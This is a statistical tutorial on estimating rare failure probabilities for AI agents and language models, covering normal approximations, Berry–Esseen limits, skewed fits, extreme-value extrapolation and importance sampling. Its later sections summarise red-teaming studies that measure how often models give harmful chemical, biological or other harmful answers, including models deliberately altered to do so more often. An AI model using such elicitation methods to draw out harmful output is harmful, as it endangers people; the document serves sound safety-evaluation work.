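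They also give exact figures for a shortened version of the St. Petersburg game, a classic puzzle about a coin-tossing bet with unlimited prizes. For a fee of 5, the player receives 2, 4, 8 or 16 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and 32 with the remaining 1/16, so the average gain is 1 per play. After 100 plays, the exact chance of not finishing ahead is 9.1%, and the normal formula gives 9.5%. After 1,000 plays, the exact chance is about 5 in a million, while the formula gives 16 in a million.

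In these gambles the normal approximation overestimates the chance of a bad result, whereas it underestimates that chance for the invented agent. The errors differ because rare large wins give the gambles positive skewness, which thins the lower tail. A test of the formula on agents with occasional big successes could therefore suggest that it is conservative, even though it dangerously underestimates the risk for an agent with occasional disasters.

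### A guaranteed limit on the error

The central limit theorem doesn't say how large n must be. The *Berry–Esseen inequality* does give a limit on the error for every n. If β is the average cubed distance of a score from its mean, ignoring signs and divided by σ³, then for every z

|P(Z_n ≤ z) − Φ(z)| ≤ C · β / √n,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the distribution of scores. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, proved that C = 0.4748 is large enough. The invented agent has β = 6.86, because almost all of its cubed deviation comes from the rare failures. With n = 100, the guaranteed limit on the error is 0.4748 × 6.86/10, or about 0.33.

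With an error limit of 33 percentage points, the estimate of 2.4% only shows that the tail probability is below about 35%, which is too loose to be useful for a tail of 5%. Shevtsova also proved a second limit, 0.3328 · (β + 0.429)/√n, which is tighter when β is large. For the invented agent it is 0.24. Runs would need about 59,000 episodes for this formula to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point.

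A smaller constant can't tighten the inequality much, because C is already close to its smallest possible value. Esseen showed in 1956 that C can't be below 0.4097, and *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018) notes that Esseen found a two-valued distribution that reaches this figure in the limit. Mathematicians have long conjectured that 0.4097 works for every distribution and every n. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves this for all n above a fixed number, but that number is about e^(10^17), far beyond the length of any run. The conjecture is still open for shorter runs, and He and Cheng use 0.4690 as the constant that holds for every n. They also cite a proof by Schulz that 0.4097 is valid at every n when scores have only two possible values. This applies to the invented agent, and the constant gives it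 a limit of 0.28, which is still worse than the limit from Shevtsova's second formula.

The limit is wide partly because it covers every threshold at once, and the largest errors are usually near the middle of the distribution. The invented agent's total falls below its mean of 58 in 32% of runs, while the normal approximation gives 50%. This gap of 18 percentage points is the largest at any threshold, so the limit of 24 points is not far above the actual maximum error. A limit for the lower tail alone could be much smaller, but this form of the inequality doesn't give one.

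### Rewards from a Markov chain

Many agents work in a setting where one result affects the next. A shop that sells out today has nothing to sell until it restocks. A *Markov chain* is the simplest model of such dependence. It moves between states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A *Markov decision process* adds an agent that chooses an action in each state. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the process is a Markov chain with a reward at each step, and the total reward is a sum of dependent terms.

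The total is still approximately normal if the chain forgets its starting point quickly enough. The main change is that σ² becomes the long-run variance,

σ² = Var(X_0) + 2 · [Cov(X_0, X_1) + Cov(X_0, X_2) + …],

where the covariances measure how strongly rewards one, two or more steps apart move together, once the chain has settled into its long-run behaviour. If bad rewards tend to follow bad ones, σ² is larger than the variance of a single reward and low totals are more likely.

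Yu, Yu and Xu (2015), in *Central-limit approach to risk-aware Markov decision processes*, use this result to calculate the value-at-risk of a policy. They also add a first correction for the fact that n is finite:

P(Z_n ≤ z) ≈ Φ(z) + φ(z)/(σ√n) · [ϱ(1 − z²)/(6σ²) − r̂(x_0)].

Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and ϱ is a constant that plays the part of the third moment, so its term corrects for skewness. The other term corrects for the starting state x_0. The function r̂(x) is the average amount by which a long run that starts in state x gets ahead of the long-run rate of reward, and it satisfies

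r̂(x) = r(x) − μ + Σ P(x, y) · r̂(y),

where r(x) is the reward in state x, P(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y, and the sum is over all states y. A shop that starts with full shelves, for instance, begins with an advantage that the long-run average leaves out.

For independent episodes the starting state doesn't matter, so only the skewness term remains. Together with the half-step correction, it raises the estimate of the invented agent's chance of a total below 0 from 3.7% to 5.7%, compared with the exact 5.1%. For a total below −50, the estimate rises from 0.004% to 0.034%, still well below the exact 0.093%. Another way to account for the asymmetry is to use a skewed distribution instead of the normal.

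Yu and colleagues take the formula from Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2003), *Spectral Theory and Limit Theorems for Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*. The formula has four conditions. The chain must be *geometrically ergodic*, meaning roughly that its distribution over states approaches the long-run one at least as fast as a shrinking geometric series. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1, which any bounded score can satisfy after rescaling, and the long-run variance must be above zero. The last condition, which is easier to overlook, is that rewards must be "strongly nonlattice". This rules out scores that all fall on an evenly spaced grid, such as +1 and −20, or 0 and 1 for failure and success. Kontoyiannis and Meyn have a separate theorem for such scores, which replaces the stepped distribution with a line joining its values at the midpoints between possible totals. The half-step correction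 uses the same midpoints.

If the transition probabilities are known, Yu and colleagues solve for the long-run share of time in each state, then for μ, r̂, σ² and ϱ, and read the value-at-risk off the corrected distribution. If they are unknown, the evaluator first estimates them from observed transitions. Yu and colleagues prove that if these estimates are accurate enough with probability at least 1 − δ, and the chain meets further conditions, the estimated long-run variance is within a chosen distance of the true one with probability at least 1 − 38δ. For 95% confidence in the variance, δ must therefore be no more than 0.13%. The guarantee covers only the error in σ². They ignore the remaining error of the normal formula because it vanishes as the run gets longer, but it is not negligible for the invented agent at 100 episodes.

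Their numerical example has 100 steps, an average reward of 0.1, ϱ = 1 and r̂(x_0) = 0.5. When σ is 1, 30% of runs have a total score of 5.134 or less. Raising σ to 1.1 lowers that threshold to 4.632, and they conclude that the two distributions are close. But the 30% level is hardly in the tail, and at the 1% level the same formula gives about −12.0 for σ = 1 and −14.4 for σ = 1.1, a gap about five times as wide.

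Yu and colleagues also use the calculation to improve a policy. They change all the policy's parameters slightly at random, calculate the risk before and after, and move the parameters in the direction that lowers the risk. Each step needs only two risk calculations, however many parameters there are. They prove that this method settles near a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

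Ma and Yu, whose two-period shop showed the harm of averaging rewards, applied the theorem to a similar shop over 500 periods. The theorem as they use it requires the reward to depend only on the current state, but the shop's sales depend on its stock both before and after customers arrive. They therefore treated each move from one stock level to the next as a state, which leaves the distribution of the total unchanged. They then estimated that distribution for every fixed ordering rule and took the lowest probability at each threshold.

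To save computation, they used only Φ(z) and left out both corrections. This also avoids a problem in their shop example, where prices and costs are whole numbers, so the rewards would fail the nonlattice condition. When they replaced each reward with its average, the lowest probability changed by about 0.2 at totals around 1,600. This shows that averaging causes serious errors over long runs too. The comparison can't show how accurate the normal approximation is, because both sides rely on it.

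In a later test, Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, did compare the normal approximation with a simulation. They studied a shop whose total discounts each later reward by a further factor of 0.95. They point out that no central limit theorem covers discounted totals, so they assumed a normal shape and calculated the mean and variance exactly. The largest gap between the normal curve and the simulated distribution was 0.012 with the full rewards and 0.145 with averaged rewards. A gap of 0.012 is good for the middle of the distribution, but it means that a true tail probability of 1% could be estimated as anything from 0 to 2.2%.

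Their result also depends on the shop's rewards being fairly even. With a discount of 0.95, the first few dozen steps make up most of the total, however long the run is. If the invented agent's scores were discounted this way, the total would have a skewness of about −1.5, the same as for an undiscounted run of 22 episodes, and adding more episodes would not reduce it.

*Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) gives a simpler proof of the central limit theorem and adds bounds that hold at every run length. Its average-reward results apply to fixed policies whose long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. Every fixed policy meets this condition if, under each policy, the process always ends up in a single group of states and keeps returning to every state in that group. An agent that can get stuck in one of several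 groups of states with different average rewards doesn't meet the condition, and the normal approximation can then fail completely.

For independent episodes, the classical version of these limits is *Hoeffding's inequality*, under which the chance of a total at least t below its mean is at most exp(−2t²/(nw²)), where w is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. For the invented agent, w is 21, and the chance that the total falls below 0 is at most 86% for a run of 100 episodes, 22% for 1,000, and about one in four million for 10,000. Unlike the Berry–Esseen limit, this limit shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, but it is of little use at the run lengths most evaluators can manage.

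### When the approximation is good enough

A quick check on the normal approximation is to compare the skewness term with the estimate it corrects. The term is −s(z² − 1)φ(z)/6, where s, the skewness of the total, is the skewness of the episode scores divided by √n. For the steadier agent and a threshold of 44, the term adds 13% to the half-step estimate, close to the 11% needed to match the exact figure. For the agent with rare losses, the term adds 55% at a threshold of 0 and almost 700% at −50. A correction above about 20% is a good reason not to report the plain normal figure. The sign of the term also shows whether the normal estimate is probably too high or too low. When the threshold is more than one standard deviation below the mean, negative skewness makes the estimate too low.

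It also helps to compare the largest single loss with the standard deviation of the total. One failure lowers the invented agent's total by 0.71 standard deviations, so its outcome depends on a few events. For the steadier agent the figure is 0.25. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five or ten expected failures per run, but it was made for the middle of the distribution. The invented agent has 20 expected failures in 1,000 episodes, and the approximation is still too low by nearly a third at two standard deviations below the mean.

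The totals of whole runs provide only a weak test of normality. The standard error of a skewness measured from M roughly normal totals is about √(6/M), which is 0.77 for ten runs. The invented agent's skewness of −0.69 is smaller than that, and it would take about 50 runs for it to reach two standard errors. Episode scores are far more plentiful, but they can mislead when failures are rare. A log of 100 episodes from this agent contains no failures 13% of the time, in which case the estimated standard deviation is 0 and the formula gives no usable answer. With 5 failures in 500 episodes, half the expected number, the normal estimate of the chance of a total below 0 is 0.008%, while convolution with the same failure rate gives 0.34%.

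When episodes are independent, the most reliable way to check the normal approximation is to compare it with the result of convolution or resampling. Both take seconds, so the normal formula has little advantage except for rough planning. It is more useful when episodes influence one another, provided σ² is the long-run variance and the run is much longer than the time over which episodes affect each other.

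## Fitting skewed distributions to total scores

The normal approximation underestimates the invented agent's risk because it treats the agent's skewed totals as symmetric. Convolution removes this error, but it needs the score of every episode and assumes that episodes are independent. An evaluator may have only the totals of a few dozen runs, or only the mean, standard deviation and skewness from someone else's report. The evaluator can then estimate the tail probability by fitting one of several standard distributions that allow for skewness. Each distribution makes an assumption about how quickly very low totals become rarer, which matters more the further the threshold is from the mean.

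### How long the skewness lasts

A total's skewness is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The invented agent's total has a skewness of −0.69 over 100 episodes and −0.34 over 400.

When every failure loses the same number of points, the skewness depends almost entirely on f, the expected number of failures in a run. If failures are rare, the skewness is about −1/√f. The size of the loss doesn't matter, because a larger loss stretches the distribution without changing its shape. An agent that lost 2,000 points per failure instead of 20 would also have a skewness of −0.69 over 100 episodes.

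Oddly, a better agent's totals are harder to approximate. If the failure rate fell from 2% to 1%, the skewness over 100 episodes would go from −0.69 to −0.98. Losses of unequal size also make the totals more skewed. If the failure rate stayed at 2% but half of the failures scored −2 and the other half −38, instead of all scoring −20, the mean total would still be 58 but the skewness would again be −0.98.

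### Four ways to allow for skewness

The methods below all use the mean μ_S, standard deviation σ_S and skewness s of a run's total, which are 58, 29.4 and −0.69 for the invented agent. If episodes are independent, an evaluator can calculate all three from the episode scores, as before. An evaluator with run totals can calculate them directly from those totals, which accounts for any dependence between episodes in a run but gives a very noisy estimate of the skewness.

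The *Edgeworth correction* is the skewness term from the previous section, added to the normal formula:

P(S_n < c) ≈ Φ(z) − φ(z) · s(z² − 1)/6, where z = (c − μ_S)/σ_S.

The formula needs no fitting beyond the three figures. Its tail is a normal tail multiplied by a polynomial, so it falls nearly as fast as the normal curve. It also isn't a true probability distribution, because it can give negative probabilities. For a total with a skewness of +0.69, this happens once the threshold is more than about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean.

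The *skew-normal distribution* adds a third parameter to the normal distribution. Its density is

f(x) = (2/ω) · φ((x − ξ)/ω) · Φ(η(x − ξ)/ω),

where ξ sets the location, ω the width and η the asymmetry. With η = 0 it is the normal distribution, and a negative η stretches the lower side. To match the three figures when s is negative, the evaluator first calculates

R = (2|s|/(4 − π))^(1/3),

and then

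ω = σ_S√(1 + R²), ξ = μ_S + Rσ_S, δ = √(π/2) · R/√(1 + R²), η = −δ/√(1 − δ²).

For the invented agent, R is 1.17, which gives ω = 45.2, ξ = 92.4 and η = −3.1. Statistical software can then calculate the tail probability. When η is about −3 or lower and the threshold c is well below the mean, this probability is almost exactly 2Φ((c − ξ)/ω). The skew-normal's lower tail is therefore almost exactly twice that of a wider normal curve, and far enough out it also falls too fast.

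Because δ can't exceed 1 in absolute value, the skewness of a skew-normal must lie between about −0.995 and 0.995. The skewness of the invented agent's total is within this range only for runs of at least 48 episodes, or at least 98 if the failure rate were 1%. If each score counted for 5% less than the one before, the total's skewness would be about −1.5, which no skew-normal can match.

The *gamma distribution* has a long upper tail, so the evaluator subtracts it from a fixed number to get a long lower tail. The total is modelled as a − G, where G has a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ:

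k = 4/s², θ = σ_S|s|/2, a = μ_S + 2σ_S/|s|.

The invented agent has k = 8.5, θ = 10.1 and a = 143.8. The tail probability is the chance that G exceeds a − c, which any spreadsheet can calculate. This method can match any skewness, and its far tail falls roughly exponentially. It also gives about 5% of runs a total above 100, which the agent can't reach. This doesn't harm the lower-tail estimate, but it shows that the curve is only an approximation.

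The *lognormal distribution* works in the same way, with a total of a − e^(m + τN), where N is a standard normal variable. The evaluator finds the number u for which u³ + 3u = |s|, and then sets

τ² = ln(1 + u²), a = μ_S + σ_S/u, m = ln(σ_S/u) − τ²/2.

For the invented agent, u is 0.225, τ is 0.222, a is 188.8 and m is 4.85. The tail probability is Φ((m − ln(a − c))/τ), which falls more slowly than an exponential tail.

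In *Extreme Value Theory*, a textbook chapter for actuaries, Hardy and Saunders (2022) describe the normal distribution as thin-tailed and the gamma and lognormal as quite fat-tailed. The grouping is loose, since they also call the exponential distribution thin-tailed, and the exponential is a gamma distribution with k = 1.

### Results for the invented agent

All the estimates in this table include the half-step correction.

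| Method | Total below 0 | Total below −50 | Total below −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5.1% | 0.093% | 0.0034% |
| Edgeworth correction | 5.7% | 0.034% | 0.00008% |
| Skew-normal | 5.5% | 0.092% | 0.0022% |
| Shifted gamma | 5.2% | 0.13% | 0.0079% |
| Shifted lognormal | 5.1% | 0.15% | 0.012% |

At a threshold of 0, all four are much better than the plain normal estimate of 2.4%, and the choice between them hardly matters. The skew-normal estimate is almost exactly right at −50, but only because its error happens to change sign near there. It is 8% too high at 0, a third too low at −100, and too low by a factor of 3.6 at −150.

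The pattern arises because the fitted curves and the exact distribution fall at different rates as failures increase. In the exact distribution, ten failures are 0.19 times as likely as nine. The same step multiplies the height of the skew-normal curve by 0.14, the gamma by 0.24 and the lognormal by 0.28. The true tail is fatter than the skew-normal's and thinner than the gamma's and lognormal's, so the estimates move apart as the threshold gets lower.

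Adding more terms to the Edgeworth correction isn't a reliable way out. The next one also uses the *excess kurtosis* κ, which measures how heavy both tails are compared with a normal distribution. It is

−φ(z) · [κ(z³ − 3z)/24 + s²(z⁵ − 10z³ + 15z)/72].

With κ = 0.45, the estimates become 5.1% at 0 and 0.095% at −50, which look very accurate. But at −50 the new term is twice as large as the previous one, so the calculation gives no reason to think the sum has converged. At −100 the estimate is 0.0006%, about a sixth of the exact figure.

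The gamma and lognormal overestimate the risk at −50 and −100, which may be the safer error, but they could underestimate it for other agents. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) discusses which distributions suit the total reward of an agent trained by trial and error. Symmetric families can't represent the skewness that often arises when later rewards are discounted, but skewed versions of them can. Both kinds have a single peak, so they can miss risks that create several. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moves through four rooms with traps that go off at random, each bringing a penalty and ending the episode, so its total rewards could form two clusters.

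If the invented agent also has the rare disaster from the section on counting, a 0.1% chance per episode of losing 200 points, its totals form a main cluster around 58 and a small one around −143. A gamma distribution with the correct mean, standard deviation and skewness overestimates the chance of a total below 0, giving 21% when the true chance is about 14%. It underestimates the chance of a total below −100, giving 5.5% when the true chance is 9.5%. The skew-normal can't be used because it can't have a skewness of −2.4.

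Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest mixtures of distributions for such cases, which can approximate any continuous distribution with enough components. Their own algorithm uses only the mean and variance, partly because the higher-order terms are much harder to compute. An evaluator who knows what the disaster is will find it simpler to calculate its probability separately and add it to the estimate for ordinary runs.

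### A skew-normal fitted to agents' behaviour

In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) used the skew-normal to let one agent check whether its model of another agent is correct. The model gives a probability for each action the other agent might take at each moment. Their program scores how well the observed actions agree with these probabilities, does the same for actions sampled from the model, and averages the difference over time. If the model is correct, this average should look like one calculated from two sets of sampled actions.

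To estimate the distribution of the average difference, the program samples N more sequences of actions from the model and calculates the average difference for each. It then fits a skew-normal distribution to the N values by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the parameters that make the observed values most probable. The search for these parameters can start from the values given by the moment formulas.

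Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the averages eventually follow a normal distribution, but found that the distribution can be heavily skewed before then. In one example, after ten time steps, a skew-normal fitted to 100 samples closely followed a histogram of 10,000 samples. The normal distribution and Student's t, which are both symmetric, did not fit these skewed distributions well. Totals over a moderate number of episodes have similarly only partly converged to a normal distribution.

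The main experiment had 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each. The model was correct in half of them and a random wrong one in the other half. The runs covered 2, 10 and 20 possible actions and N of 10, 50 and 100, and the program rejected a model when its p-value was below 0.01. With N = 50, the program made the correct decision at nearly 100% of time steps for most ways of scoring the actions. The worst results came from a score based only on how often each action occurred. This score could not tell random behaviours apart because their long-run frequencies are all the same, so a better fitted distribution would not have helped.

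Raising N from 10 to 50 improved accuracy by up to 10%, and raising it from 50 to 100 added almost nothing. Average accuracy was 90% even with N = 10. But in one example with N = 10, the fitted curve was as skewed as the family allows, which they treat as a sign that the sample was too small. This can happen when all the data lie on one side of ξ, because the likelihood then keeps rising as η becomes more extreme. They note that one can simply limit the range of η. An evaluator fitting ten run totals could do the same, but the chosen limit would then determine the shape of the tail, rather than the runs.

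These results are weaker evidence for tail probabilities than the accuracy suggests. The program's p-value is the height of the fitted curve at the observed value divided by its height at the peak, not the area of the tail. For a normal curve, this ratio is 0.01 about three standard deviations from the mean, where the area in both tails is 0.24%. The fitted tail area at that point could be wrong by a factor of three or four with little effect on the share of correct decisions.

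Accuracy was also mixed when the other agent's actions depended on the first agent's, because the first agent might never trigger the behaviour that its model got wrong. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) includes a test of this kind in a wider study of agents that plan around guesses about one another. An evaluator has the same problem if the test episodes never create the conditions in which the agent fails.

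### Benchmark scores are rarely normal

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) looks for a small set of benchmarks that can predict a model's scores on the rest. It also reports one of the broadest checks on the shape of benchmark score distributions. It tests for normality with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which compares ordered data with what a normal distribution would produce, and corrects for running many tests.

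| Scores tested | Models | Benchmarks where the test rejected normality |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test | 5,452 | 57 of 57 |
| Tasks of MTEB, a test of text-embedding models | 263 | 56 of 56 |
| Benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards | 118 | 60 of 114 |

Smola attributes the lower share in the last row to having fewer scores per benchmark, which makes the test less able to detect a departure. The test statistic W is 1 for a perfect match, and its median was 0.84 for MMLU and 0.89 for MTEB. These departures are substantial, so the test didn't detect them merely because it had thousands of models. One likely reason for them is that the scores are bounded and often move in steps, as an agent's total does.

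These scores come from many different models, each measured on the same benchmark, so they don't show how one agent's total varies between runs. They do show that normality is a poor default assumption for evaluation scores. Smola predicts scores with a formula that needs only means and correlations, and it remains the best linear predictor whatever the distribution. A tail probability calculated from a normal curve can be wrong, however, because it depends on the part of the distribution where the curve is least accurate.

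### When a good fit has the wrong tail

The main objection to fitting any of these families is that the fit depends mostly on the middle of the data. Hardy and Saunders warn that methods such as maximum likelihood can describe a sample well overall and still misjudge the extreme tail, especially beyond the range of the data. In 100 runs of the invented agent, about 95 end above 0. The curve is fitted mainly to those 95, so its shape below 0 comes largely from the formula.

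A goodness-of-fit test may not detect a poor fit in the lower tail. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. Suppose an agent's totals are normal with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 29.4, except that one run in a hundred loses a further 200 points. The true cumulative distribution is never more than one percentage point from that of the normal distribution without the losses. With 100 runs and a normal curve fitted to the same data, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the gap exceeds about nine percentage points. The true chance of a total below −50 is about 1%, but the normal distribution without the losses gives 0.012%.

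The *Anderson–Darling test* gives the tails more weight, so a single run at −142 would count for more. But 37% of samples of 100 runs would contain no such run, and then no test could detect the difference. The invented agent's totals move in steps of 21, and any smooth curve is at least 13 percentage points away from the true distribution at some total. With enough runs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would therefore reject every smooth family, including one with an accurate tail.

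*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) includes these tests in a routine for organisations with little data on AI failures. In a warehouse-picking example, the evaluator starts with a distribution of picking times from the system that the AI replaces. As data from the AI system arrive, the evaluator refits the distribution by maximum likelihood, runs one of the two tests, and switches to a heavier-tailed family or a mixture if the fit is poor. This is sensible for everyday performance but can be slow for rare failures, because the evaluator switches to a heavier tail only after enough bad results for the current distribution to fail the test.

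Perrier also proposes adding a heavy tail from the start. A gamma distribution describes ordinary results, and with a small probability ε the result comes from a heavy-tailed distribution instead:

F(t) = (1 − ε) · F_gamma(t) + ε · F_heavy(t).

Here F(t) is the chance of a result no greater than t, and large results are bad. Until there are data, experts can set ε and the weight of the tail by judgement. At extreme thresholds, almost all of the estimated risk comes from the second term, so the estimate mostly reflects the experts' opinion. It can still be useful if the evaluator presents it as expert opinion. The extreme-value methods in the next section are meant to estimate the shape of the tail from the most extreme results.

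A plot can show errors in the tail that a single test statistic hides. The evaluator sorts the run totals, plots the share of runs at or below each one on a logarithmic scale, and draws the fitted curves on top. A factor of two then takes up the same distance at 1% as at 50%, which makes tail errors easier to see. On this scale a normal tail bends steadily downwards, while a gamma tail becomes nearly straight. The lowest few points are very noisy because they count only a few runs. With 100 runs the plot stops at 1%, so it can't help anyone choose between the gamma and the skew-normal at 0.1%.

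Runs that were not used in the fit give a more direct check. The evaluator fixes the family and its parameters, then compares the predicted number of new runs below the threshold with the actual number. If the normal formula predicts 2.4% bad runs for the invented agent, six or more in 100 new runs would be enough to reject it at the 5% level. But at the true rate of 5.1%, six or more would occur only about 40% of the time. Detecting this twofold error 80% of the time would take roughly 270 new runs, or 27,000 episodes. An evaluator who tries several families on the new runs and keeps the best one has also used those runs for fitting, and needs another set to check the result.

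Reporting results from several families takes little extra work and shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of family. For the invented agent, the four estimates range from 5.1% to 5.7% at a threshold of 0 and from 0.034% to 0.15% at −50, and they differ by a factor of about 150 at −100. The difference at 0 is negligible compared with the uncertainty in a failure rate estimated from 500 episodes, but the difference at −100 is so large that reporting only one estimate would be misleading.

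The true value can lie outside the range, though. At a threshold of 0, all four estimates are slightly above the exact probability. They can also agree closely and all be badly wrong. They use the same mean, standard deviation and skewness, so they all miss a disaster that is absent from the log.

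## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

If a kind of failure never occurred in a test, the rule for zero observed failures gives only a loose upper limit on its probability. A tighter estimate without far more testing requires an extra assumption. Extreme-value extrapolation assumes that results worse than any observed continue the pattern of the worst observed results. Importance sampling assumes that the evaluator can make failures more common and calculate by how much. The milestone method assumes that the failure happens only through a known series of stages.

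### Extrapolating from the worst results

Unlike the skewed curves, which take their shape from all the runs, extreme-value methods fit only the worst ones. They rely on a theorem that, for most common distributions, results beyond an extreme enough cut-off approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. Since low totals are the bad ones here, the evaluator reverses the sign and works with the loss L = −S_n. Among runs whose loss exceeds a cut-off v, the share that exceed it by more than y is

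P(L > v + y | L > v) ≈ (1 + γy/θ)^(−1/γ).

The scale θ sets how far typical losses go beyond the cut-off, and the shape γ sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. When γ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/θ), an exponential tail. A positive γ gives a fatter tail with occasional enormous losses, and a negative γ means no loss can exceed v + θ/|γ|.

The fit takes five steps:

1. Choose v so that a small share of the M runs, such as the worst 10%, have larger losses. Let k be the number of these runs.
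2. Subtract v from each of the k losses, and calculate the mean m and variance V of the results.
3. Set γ = (1 − m²/V)/2 and θ = m(1 + m²/V)/2, or use these values to start a maximum-likelihood fit.
4. For a threshold c beyond the cut-off, estimate P(S_n < c) ≈ (k/M) · (1 + γ(−c − v)/θ)^(−1/γ).
5. Repeat with other cut-offs. If the estimate changes a lot, the data probably don't reach far enough into the tail.

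The shape γ is very hard to estimate from a small test. With 100 runs and the worst ten beyond the cut-off, its standard error is about 0.3 when the true value is near 0. For a threshold 5θ beyond the cut-off, γ = 0 gives a tail probability of 0.07%, γ = 0.3 gives 0.5%, and γ = −0.3 makes such a total impossible. An evaluator can avoid this instability by fixing γ at 0, but the estimate then depends on the tail being exponential.

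Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the γ = 0 version to forecast a language model's behaviour over many more prompts than they tested. A single response either shows an unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so a test with no bad responses gives nothing to extrapolate. They therefore measured each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. They converted it to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

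log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

This is an exponential tail with θ = −1/a. One prompt in n has a score above −(log n + b)/a, and this threshold converts back to an elicitation probability. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed.) The choice of score is also an assumption. The paper's justification is an analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing effort rises.

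The main tests used prompts designed to elicit dangerous chemical and biological information from two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, the tests mostly measured the probability that a prompt would produce one specific harmful sentence. An extreme-value method used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. Its average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or about 250, for a lognormal-type curve fitted to all the tested prompts. The extreme-value forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the curve's forecast was too low 72% of the time.

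Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so the probabilities were mostly very small.

The method did better on a quantity closer to a tail probability, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a fixed level. It was typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, compared with 2,000 or more for the fitted curve, even though few or no tested prompts had exceeded the level. This supports fitting the tail separately, but it doesn't show that the method works for every rare event. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, they relied on only ten scores, and the new prompts came from the same source as the old ones.

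An exponential tail overestimates the risk for the invented agent. The agent has five or more failures in 5.1% of runs and six or more in 1.5%, so 30% of runs that reach five failures also reach a sixth. An exponential tail applies the same 30% to every later failure, which gives a 0.013% chance of a total below −100. The exact chance is 0.0034%, because the share of runs that reach the next failure falls each time.

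Extrapolation can also underestimate the chance, because, like resampling, it misses disasters that are absent from the log. If one episode in 100,000 lost 200 points, a test of 100 runs would usually contain no such episode. Extrapolation would still give about 0.013%, but the true chance of a total below −100 would be about 0.10%.

### Making failures more common and correcting for it

Importance sampling replaces the agent with an altered version that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight that undoes the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original agent produces outcome x, g(x) the probability that the altered version does, and h(x) a mark of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

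Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ g(x) · [p(x)/g(x)] · h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the altered version's outcomes. With N outcomes x_1, …, x_N sampled from that version, the estimate is therefore

(1/N) · Σ [p(x_i)/g(x_i)] · h(x_i).

If the altered version produces a certain failure 50 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered version can produce every failure the original can.

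For the invented agent, the altered version could fail in 10% of episodes instead of 2%. A run with K failures then has a weight of (0.02/0.10)^K · (0.98/0.90)^(100 − K). About 450 runs of this version estimate the 0.0034% chance of a total below −100 with a standard error of one tenth of its value. The same precision would take about 2.9 million runs of the original agent.

Raising the failure rate further can ruin the estimate. Runs with 10 to 12 failures account for over 99% of the chance of a total below −100. If the altered agent failed in 30% of episodes, a test of 450 runs would have less than a 1% chance of including a run with 12 or fewer failures. The estimate would nearly always be far too low, and the error would be hard to detect from the test results because the heavily weighted runs would be missing. The estimate would still be unbiased, since an enormous estimate from a rare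 test would balance the low ones.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five open-weight language models with between about 1 and 14 billion parameters. They altered a copy of each model to make it more likely to give harmful answers, but kept it close enough to the original to limit the spread of the weights. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

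Angell and colleagues first sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 responses. Importance sampling reproduced most of these probabilities with 1,000 samples per request. They report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

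The agreement is convincing for probabilities of about 1% but much less so near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful answer on average, and if they contain exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the probability runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers. The smallest estimates are much lower, down to 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, and no feasible amount of direct sampling could check them.

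Paraphrasing that request raised the estimate to 0.15% for the most harmful of 25 versions. To forecast risk on new wording, the researchers randomly split 7,725 paraphrases, using 30% for testing and 70% to represent later use. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Forecasts from this formula matched the held-out prompts well. However, paraphrases of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which would make this test easier than forecasting risk on new requests.

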